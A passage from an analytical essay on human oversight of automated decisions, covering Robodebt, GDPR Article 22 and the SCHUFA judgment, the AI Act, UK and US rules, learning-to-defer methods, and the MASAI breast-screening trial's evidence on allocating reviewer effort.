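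Before Robodebt, an official who found such a mismatch could ask the employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier and from a firm that no longer existed. If she couldn't, the government kept the averaged figure. In Michigan, a claimant had ten days to answer an online questionnaire, and the agency could treat a failure to respond as evidence of fraud. Many people had stopped checking their accounts because they no longer claimed benefits.

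At both agencies, the affected person's only role was to stop a debt that would otherwise go ahead, though the agencies could have described her chance to correct the record as leaving the decision with her. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 have cheated, and 60% of the innocent ones see the letter in time and can prove their case. The agency clears 540 people and accuses 460, of whom 360 are innocent. Nearly four in five accusations are then wrong because the agency treats an unanswered letter as proof. If it had to obtain payroll records before accusing anyone, those 360 people wouldn't have needed to answer.

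The default also hides errors. Early government figures suggested that about a fifth of Australians who received a first letter were found to owe nothing after they explained their circumstances. That count left out everyone who paid because they had lost their payslips or assumed the government was right. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt, and it later repaid or cancelled debts for more than 400,000 people. Adding a reviewer would have achieved little if she could also have relied on averaged income.

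A right to contest such decisions, where the law provides one, comes too late for someone who never opened the letter. Neither agency could claim the urgency that might justify acting first in a suicide or murder case. Many Robodebt letters concerned payments made years before, and spending another month getting records from an employer would have cost the government very little.

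## What does the law require of each placement?

Michigan's unemployment agency could accuse someone of fraud before any employee had read her case. The European Union restricts such decisions through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. An operator may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

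Article 22 assumes a human who works for the operator. If that person genuinely reviews each case before the decision takes effect, the decision isn't solely automated and the restriction doesn't apply. Otherwise the person gets involved only when someone complains. A cardholder who answers her bank's text makes the decision herself, so Article 22 matters less in her case. But if the bank blocks the card of everyone who doesn't reply, those decisions are automated, and the bank may need one of the article's exceptions.

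The article doesn't say how much a reviewer must do. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and a token gesture doesn't count. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber on similar grounds, after the company had closed the accounts of drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but nobody had given the drivers a hearing, and the court found the employees' part little more than symbolic.

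### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman with a poor score, she asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

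The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023. The reasoning in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, has three steps:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include a calculated probability.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
3. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, so the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

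A score is therefore itself a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Suppose the bank employs a loan officer who opens every application after it has been scored and clicks "refuse" or "approve". If she nearly always follows the score, her click can't take it outside Article 22. To show that the score falls outside the article, SCHUFA would need evidence about how its customers behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score's status depends on a factual finding about lenders. The same score might not be a decision if lenders treated it as one consideration among many, and SCHUFA doesn't control whether they do.

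Neither an override rate nor a high rate of agreement shows how much the score influences the officer's decisions. If she refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, the bank could test that influence by giving her 100 similar files with the scores hidden. If she refused only 60 of those applicants, the score would probably account for about 37 of the original 97 refusals.

The judgment leaves open how far its reasoning applies when one bank both calculates the score and decides on the loan. Its concern about a gap in protection depended on three separate parties being involved, and it carries less weight when a single bank can explain both steps. The CJEU also didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the National Law Review, it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German rule covered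 the use of scores but not their calculation.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that the agency must tell an applicant, in terms she can understand, what procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the applicant's interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy. An applicant can't contest a score effectively without knowing, for example, that an old address counted against her.

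### Article 22 has not changed yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the amended article would list the cases in which operators may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let operators rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

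EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The wider contract exception would probably matter more in practice. A bank with plenty of loan officers currently struggles to show that it needs to automate refusals. Under the proposal, it could let software refuse applicants and bring in an officer only for those who complained.

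No amendment to Article 22 had passed by late November 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies to systems that only advise a human. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess job applicants, students or borrowers. The high-risk category excludes software that detects financial fraud, so these rules wouldn't cover a bank's system for flagging stolen cards.

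Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 places the matching duties on the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The two articles fit both a desk nurse who screens alerts and a ward doctor who acts on them, since their employer can train and instruct them, but not a patient who decides for herself.

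The duty to help people "remain aware" of automation bias is weak, because the bias can persist in people who know about it. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because, according to the EDPS, a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer is less likely to follow it.

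Article 86 gives the affected person a right to ask the operator what role the AI system played in its procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike her rights under Article 22, this right applies even when a human was involved in the decision. A job applicant rejected after a recruiter read an AI ranking could use it even if the recruiter had thought carefully. However, an explanation doesn't oblige the employer to reconsider.

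The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. BNT reports in *ЕС забранява приложенията за разголване с помощта на изкуствен интелект* that, under the political agreement of May 2026, rules for systems in areas such as employment, education and border control apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into products such as lifts or toys apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers adopted this part of the package on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

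Articles 14 and 26 are in the chapter on high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed to delay. It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already exists. One could argue that it does because Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is in the same chapter as Articles 14 and 26. An operator would be unwise to assume either answer until a court or regulator decides.

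### The EDPS's stricter standard

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight says that it offers no legal interpretation, but it sets a higher standard than the AI Act. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when that involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Oversight by a reviewer who has all the abilities in Article 14 but never improves a decision would meet neither definition.

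The paper proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is automated. This presumption resembles the SCHUFA reasoning but would also apply inside a single organisation. A hospital or police force would have to treat its software as if it acted alone and design safeguards on that basis, regardless of staff job descriptions.

The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine both the software and the staff who use it. They would look at how often staff follow the software's recommendations, whether staff see them before forming their own view, and whether managers welcome disagreement. One such audit covered VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, and found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats that figure as a reason to ask whether the officers are using their own judgment,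 though the answer also depends on how often VioGén is wrong.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated in UK law if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can also set by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

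The UK data protection regulator had already described what counts as a real review in its guidance on AI, which it wrote for the older law. Reviewers should check a recommendation instead of routinely applying it, and weigh it alongside other factors. They need the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs, the operator's decisions may count as solely automated. An operator therefore needs records of what reviewers looked at and why they agreed, and a list of the cases where they disagreed.

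Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK operators can now leave most significant decisions to software if they tell the person affected about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

An EU lender that has no exception to rely on cannot use its system at all without a convincing human reviewer, so it may be tempted to employ one for show. A UK lender is less tempted because it can admit that software decides and offer an appeal. But the human then gets involved only after the decision and helps only people who notice the mistake and complain. Many of the Australians who received Robodebt letters neither noticed the mistake nor complained.

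### American rules for particular decisions

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, but states have written rules for particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

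Arizona's HB 2175, effective from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Both laws require backend review only for decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer may still let software approve claims. The threshold rule supports this difference, since a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money and a wrong denial can leave a sick person untreated. The laws also prohibit doctors from signing denials without opening the file, as Cigna's doctors did in 1.2 seconds. A log showing one second per denial would be strong evidence of a breach, but longer times wouldn't prove compliance, because a file can stay open for ten minutes without being read.

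In September 2026 California also banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. The ban is hard to apply when a manager signs whatever the software proposes. Separate rules on automated decisions from California's privacy regulator, which businesses must follow from January 2027, offer a useful standard. Under those rules, a human is involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager decides at the point of action, but the worker has no part in the decision.

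### Software for doctors and software for patients

Whether the FDA regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on who receives the software's advice. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, and the FDA explains the exemption in guidance it last revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she treats a patient.

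Software that gives the same advice to a patient or a relative doesn't qualify. A program that suggests a new drug to a doctor could therefore reach the market without FDA review, while a version that suggested it to her patient would count as a medical device. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products. Apple's high-blood-pressure feature would have needed clearance even if its notices went to doctors, because it analyses pulse signals.

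The exemption relies on the clinician to catch bad advice. A developer can support its claim to the exemption with plain descriptions of the software's purpose, data, logic and testing, but these show only that a clinician could check the advice. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. The FDA reasoned in the 2022 version of its guidance that a clinician who has to act urgently may not have time for an independent review.

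The exemption is too lenient for busy clinicians, and it may be too strict for patients who can check a suggestion themselves. Still, doctors usually know which side effects to look for, and most patients don't. A better rule would depend on whether the particular recipient can test the advice before acting on it.

### Do the rules test whether the human changes anything?

| Rule | Placement it assumes | What the human must be able to do | Evidence of compliance |
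|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Backend review, or intervention after a complaint | Consider all relevant data and change the decision | Reasons in the file, and decisions that don't simply track the score |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Either, if the overseer works for the operator | Understand, disregard, override and stop the system | Design documents, training records and logs |
| UK Act of 2025 | Backend review, or intervention after a complaint | Weigh the output and go against it | Records of what reviewers assessed |
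| SB 1120 and HB 2175 | Backend review of denials | Judge medical necessity for the individual patient | Licences, reasons and time spent in the file |
| FDA guidance | Decision at the point of action by a clinician | Review the basis for the advice | Labelling and descriptions of data and logic |

An employer could produce most of this evidence even if its reviewer read every file, wrote down her reasons and never caught a mistake. SB 1120 comes closer to requiring a check on results, because insurers must periodically review their software's performance and outcomes, but that duty doesn't cover the doctor who checks the software. The SCHUFA test measures how much lenders rely on the score, not accuracy. A bank could weaken the link between score and refusal by approving 20 low-scoring applicants at random, but only those applicants would benefit.

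An outcome test would measure whether decisions are better with the reviewer than without her. Airports already do something similar, using X-ray software that sometimes inserts a fictional weapon into the image of a bag and records whether the screener spots it. The EDPS suggests the same technique for people who oversee automated decisions, and also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works.

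Some failures would be hard to find in any other way, because training certificates and a working override button wouldn't reveal them. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

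A test must also count the correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose an insurer's software is wrong on 2% of 10,000 claims and a doctor corrects 80% of those mistakes, or 160. If she wrongly changes more than 160 of the 9,800 correct decisions, about 1.6%, her review does more harm than good, assuming the two kinds of error are equally bad. The insurer could test her on 50 claims with known mistakes and 200 without. If she caught 40 of the 50, her true detection rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. If she left all 200 alone, the insurer could be 95% confident that she wrongly changes fewer than 1.5% of correct decisions. At ten minutes a claim, the test would take about 42 hours, a small amount of time for a company that denies hundreds of thousands of claims.

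An employer that fires five people a year would need fifty years of real cases to run the same test. Many decisions also have no answer that anyone can check. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and two sensible managers can disagree about whether a worker deserved to lose his job. If regulators punished low scores anyway, operators might choose easy test cases or warn reviewers when a test was coming.

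Another objection is that a hearing can be valuable even when it changes nothing. A worker may reasonably want someone to listen before he loses his job, even if reviewers don't improve accuracy on average. A test based only on outcomes could even justify removing the human wherever software does better alone, which seems inconsistent with a right to human intervention.

These objections are strongest for small employers and for decisions that depend on judgment. They are much weaker for insurance denials, where a panel of doctors can agree on the right decision for each claim in a sample without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. A regulator could require large insurers to run such a test each year and publish the results. It could also keep the duty to hear the patient, which insurers should owe regardless of their test scores.

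## Where does an hour of human effort change the most?

An insurer that tests its reviewers may find that they correct very few mistakes. It could then move their time to setting the threshold, choosing which cases a person sees, auditing samples, hearing appeals, or deciding whether to stop the system. An hour spent on some of these tasks changes outcomes far more than an hour spent on others. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a wrongly denied scan helps one patient, but if she spends an afternoon discovering that the software rejects every scan ordered under an old billing code, she helps everyone whose claim would have failed for that reason.

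### Halving the false alarms

In the example of 100,000 payments, halving the false-positive rate removes about 500 of the 999 false flags. At ten minutes each, that saves 83 hours of review every time the bank runs the system. If an engineer needs 200 hours to halve the rate, perhaps by adding customers' travel bookings to the model's inputs, the review time saved exceeds the engineer's time during the third run. With one run a day, the change saves about 30,000 hours a year.

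This assumes that the improved model still catches 90% of frauds. The bank could instead halve the rate in an afternoon by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more frauds. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the model would miss five more frauds. The analyst would have confirmed about four of them, so the bank would lose roughly 42 more units to fraud. It would also wrongly block about 25 fewer cards, which leaves a net loss of about 17 units, and it would save 84 hours of the analyst's time. The change is worthwhile if an hour of her time costs more than about a fifth of a unit.

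A threshold also needs attention after launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates a Google system on mammograms from England's National Health Service. When researchers ran it alongside normal care at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the new data differed from the old. People who review single cases may not notice such a change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a clinician can recognise an output that contradicts the patient in front of her, but routine use of one sepsis model did not reveal its declining accuracy across patients as a whole.

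### Which flags need an analyst?

The bank can also save time by sending the analyst only some of the flags. Suppose the 1,089 flags fall into three groups by score, and in each group she passes 85% of true flags and 5% of false ones. The last three columns give the expected loss in units.

| Score | Flags | Frauds among them | Block every card | Analyst reviews | Cardholder decides by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
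| High | 100 | 50 | 50 | 78 | 154 |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 270 | 59 | 109 |
| Low | 689 | 10 | 679 | 49 | 78 |

In the high-scoring group, the analyst's review increases the bank's losses, because the frauds she wrongly dismisses cost more than she saves by sparing honest customers. If the bank blocks the high group, gives her the middle group and texts the rest, she works 50 hours instead of the 180 she would need to review everything, and the bank loses 187 units instead of 186. Both loss figures leave out the ten frauds the model never flagged.

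An hour of her review saves the most in the middle group, about one unit compared with sending texts. In the low group, an hour saves about a quarter of a unit.

### When should a model pass a case on?

Computer scientists call a model's freedom to decline a case the reject option. It goes back to C.-K. Chow in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Suppose a mistake costs 1, passing a case to a person costs *c*, and the model thinks the answer is "yes" with probability *p*. Under Chow's rule, the model

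- answers "yes" if *p* > 1 − *c*;
- answers "no" if *p* < *c*;
- passes the case on if *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for passing a case on, *c*, is 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The model then decides alone whenever it is more than 80% sure, whether it is 88% or 96% sure. If *c* is above 0.5, the model never passes a case on, because even a coin toss would have a lower expected penalty.

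*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining a case: it may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases but can fail on unfamiliar ones, since a model may be very confident about a kind of case it has never seen.

The rule also assigns the same penalty to every case passed to the person, as if the person were equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the model accounts for the person's strengths and weaknesses. They showed that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is constant.

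Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad. If *x* is what the model knows about the case, *Y* the true answer and *M* the human's answer, the system should refer the case when

P(*M* = *Y* | *x*) ≥ max over *y* of P(*Y* = *y* | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the human is right, and the right side is the chance that the model's best guess is right. So the case goes to the human when her expected error is no higher than the model's. If her time costs *k* per case, her expected error has to be at least *k* lower than the model's.

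Madras and colleagues illustrate the idea with skin cancer. Some melanomas lack pigment, which makes them hard to recognise. Suppose the model is right about 70% of these cases and the doctor about 60%. With *c* = 0.2, Chow's rule sends them to the doctor because the model is less than 80% sure, so the clinic makes more mistakes. On ordinary moles, suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 95%. Chow's rule leaves these to the model. Learning to defer reverses both choices, provided the five-point gain in accuracy on ordinary moles is worth the doctor's time on each one.

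To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "refer" as one more possible answer, and use past cases for which they have both the expert's answer and the true one. The model learns its task and the referral rule together, so it can specialise in the cases the expert finds hard. Madras and colleagues add that if the human is biased against a group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to that person. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data, and Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment used simulated experts, so neither study shows how well the method works with radiologists under real working conditions.

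Dividing cases between the human and the model also has a problem in principle. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the part of the system that assigns cases needs fairly detailed information about where the human is better and where the model is. It can't have all of this information when the human relies on facts the system never receives. For example, an analyst who can look up travel bookings may judge travellers' payments much better than the model, but if the model has no data on who is travelling, it can't pick out those payments for her.

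Sometimes it is better to ask the human for a fact than to give her the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case where the human and the machine each have part of the relevant information. Alone, each is right half the time, so dividing the cases between them doesn't improve accuracy, but a predictor that combines their information does better. For example, a bank knows that someone used a card in Paris, and the cardholder knows whether she is there.

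### What the routing rule keeps from the reviewer

Many operators send reviewers the outputs with low confidence scores, as some UK government guidance suggests. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested which outputs such a rule would select. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She used eight reasonable configurations, which differed, for instance, in whether the instructions included worked examples. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

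Yorke then applied one hypothetical rule to all eight, referring every output with a score below 0.99. The share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. At ten minutes per referred output, review would take between two and 82 hours.

In her default configuration, the rule referred 36.0% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate. These figures imply that about 240 of the 365 labels that differed from the human coding would have reached a reviewer. When the model had to reason step by step first, only about six of 378 would have, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected only those.

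The low figure may come from the way Yorke extracted the scores. She took the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic at one point in its output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. So the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It also covers only one model and one task, with no actual reviewers. But an operator could easily extract scores the same way, and a manager who compared only the accuracy figures wouldn't notice the problem.

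Sending a reviewer only the cases on which several configurations disagree would not solve the problem either. All eight configurations gave the same label to 191 questions for which the human coders had chosen a different one. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes, but the reviewer would not see the questions to check.

### One radiologist or two

In MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast screening, researchers at Lund University in Sweden tested a way of allocating human attention. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Radiologists therefore do roughly 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer.

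In the trial's standard group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies, that top tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detects.

The software also helped radiologists read the scans. They saw the score for every scan, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software could mark suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the scan without the marks, then looked at the marked areas. They were instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

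The results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the interval cancer counts.

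| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. For every 1,000 readings, they found 5.5 cancers with AI and 2.4 without it.

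The interval cancers matter because a programme that cuts second readings might miss more of the dangerous tumours. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is just below that limit. The trial is good evidence that the new procedure is not much worse on this measure. It doesn't establish that the procedure is better, although Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases".

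MASAI also can't separate the effect of choosing which scans got a second reading from the effect of helping radiologists read. Removing second readings can't reveal more cancers, so the additional ones were presumably found because of the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the top 1%. Some of these cancers may never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 without it, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Every woman's scan still had at least one human reader, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so the result supports moving the second reader's time to high-risk scans but not removing the first reader.

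### When a single case deserves the hour

Reviewing cases one by one still changes the most when mistakes are serious and irreversible and cases are few. Spending two more hours on each of the 200 or so police referrals that OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026 would have taken about 400 hours, less than one full-time employee works in three months. If that prevented one armed police visit to an innocent person's home, many people would think the time well spent.

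Adjusting a threshold is also harder for decisions such as police referrals, because the company has little feedback to calibrate against. A bank learns within weeks which of thousands of payments were fraudulent, but a company that refers 200 people to the police may never learn which of them would have hurt someone. Lowering the average error rate also doesn't help someone the police have already arrested.

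The case for individual review is also strong when the model's data lacks an important fact, such as the nurse's request that explained why a father sent his doctor a photograph. An engineer can add travel bookings to a fraud model because many customers have them, but she can't add a field for every innocent reason to take an alarming picture. A reviewer can find out the reason, but only if the operator lets her contact people or obtain records.

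### How much is a reviewer worth?

An operator can estimate what a reviewer contributes from three numbers. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs she spoils. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each case she reviews removes on average

*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *w*

errors. Take the insurer whose software is wrong on 2% of 10,000 claims and whose doctor corrects 80% of the mistakes, or 160. If she also spoils 0.5% of the correct decisions, or 49, then at ten minutes a claim she removes one error, on balance, every 15 hours.

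Now the insurer installs a better version that is wrong on only 0.5% of claims. If the doctor works as before, she corrects 40 claims and introduces errors into about 50, so her review has become harmful. An operator should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy again whenever it changes the model.

An operator can estimate *d* and *w* by testing her on planted errors mixed with correct cases, but the test can include only the kinds of error its designers thought of. The operator also has to make sure that no planted error leads to a real denial or arrest.

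Blind second readings can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant as a test. In ordinary double reading in the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, which saves time but makes it hard to tell what she would have noticed alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists didn't know the AI's results. Scans with high AI scores went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, so the researchers could see what each reader contributed. Some checks still need evidence from outside the file, such as an employer's payroll records.

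Neither method reveals cases the system should have flagged and didn't. An operator can look for those by auditing unflagged cases at random, but this takes a lot of time when the condition is rare. In the bank's example, about one unflagged payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. An auditor with 83 hours could read 500 of them and would have only a 5% chance of coming across a fraud. A 95% chance would require reading about 30,000, which would take nearly 5,000 hours. She would do better to read mostly payments that scored just below the threshold, plus a small random sample of the rest in case the model scores some kind of fraud as safe.

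Waiting for the outcome can take less effort than reviewing every case. The MASAI researchers didn't need to reread every normal scan, because missed cancers eventually appeared in women's medical records. A missed fraud usually appears on the customer's statement. A patient who pays a wrongly denied bill leaves no such record of the error, so insurers need random audits of their denials more than banks need random audits of unflagged payments.

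Some faults appear only when people look at many cases together. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which an overseer can judge from weeks of decisions but not from a single decision. Collecting the data is easier than making someone responsible for acting on it, and an audit changes little without that responsibility. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and documenting AI systems in use, and found that few of these tools connect what they detect to a person who must answer for it.

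### What appeals reveal and what they hide

Appeals give an operator unusually good information about individual cases, because the person appealing often supplies a fact the system lacked. But people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly denied patients appeal and 2% of the rest do, the insurer receives 36 appeals and should reverse 20 of the denials.

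The true error rate is 20%, but the appeal results could be misread as much lower or much higher. The organization might point out that it reversed only 20 of 1,000 denials, which suggests an error rate of 2%, while a critic might point out that it lost 56% of its appeals, which suggests that most denials are wrong.

Australia's early Robodebt figures were misleading in the first way. Appeals can also hide differences between groups. If patients who can't take time off work appeal half as often, the insurer will reverse half as many of their wrong denials and may conclude that it treats them well.

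To correct for this, the insurer could take 100 denied patients who did not appeal and review their claims as thoroughly as if they had. In the example, about 19 of those denials would be wrong. Even at an hour each, the reviews would take less than three working weeks.

Reviewing appeals often uncovers errors, but it helps only the patients who appeal. More than half of the 36 appeals lead to a correction, compared with a fifth of denials chosen at random, but 180 wrongly denied patents get nothing. The insurer can help more of them by finding out what caused each reversed denial. If 15 of the 20 reversed denials came from the same faulty rule, it can search its records for everyone else that rule affected and pay them without waiting for an appeal.

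### Stopping a system, or not starting it

An hour spent deciding whether to stop a system can change more than an hour spent on anything else on the list. Michigan's software made about 22,000 fraud findings on its own, and 93% of them were wrong. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken about 3,700 hours. If the agency had instead spent 40 hours checking a random 20 of the first findings against employers' records, at two hours each, it could have expected to find 18 or 19 wrong, which would have been ample reason to switch the software off.

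Stopping a system can also do harm. If the bank in the example switched off its fraud model, it would give up the benefit of the texts and lose about 560 more units per run. An operator therefore needs a fallback. It should also decide in advance what result would make it stop, because managers who have just paid for a system will be reluctant to read the evidence against it. Yorke found that the EU's AI Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system under certain conditions, while UK documents mention pausing only in non-binding guidance.

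Green argues that individual reviewers can't reliably do what the law expects of them, and he wants to move much of the effort to before a system is used. Under his proposal, an agency must first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so. A democratic body must then approve the agency's justification before launch. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, so affected people aren't left to prove the system's faults afterwards.

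Current rules fall well short of this. According to Yorke, the AI Act lets developers of many high-risk systems assess their own products, and requires independent authorisation only for particular uses, such as some biometric identification by police. UK guidance relies mostly on approval inside the organisation. In both places, organisations keep much of the choice over what to measure and what counts as good enough.

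One objection to advance approval is that it is slow, and delay also harms people. MASAI began enrolling women in 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in 2026. If AI-supported reading finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a programme that screens 500,000 women a year finds about 700 fewer cancers for each year it waits. The other objection is that approval protects people only on average. An approved system that is wrong on 2% of 10,000 decisions still wrongs 200 people, who need someone to hear their cases right away.

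The second objection is right about what individuals need, but an agency can justify its system in advance and still hear appeals and review the most serious cases individually. Its staff will have more time for both if the system makes fewer mistakes. The first objection is harder to answer because careful tests take time, but approval can come in stages. The MASAI researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled, and required more than three cancers to be found per 1,000 women in the AI group. They found 6.1 per 1,000 and continued the trial. An agency could likewise begin with a few hundred cases and a fixed limit on errors, and seek permission to expand only if it stays within that limit.
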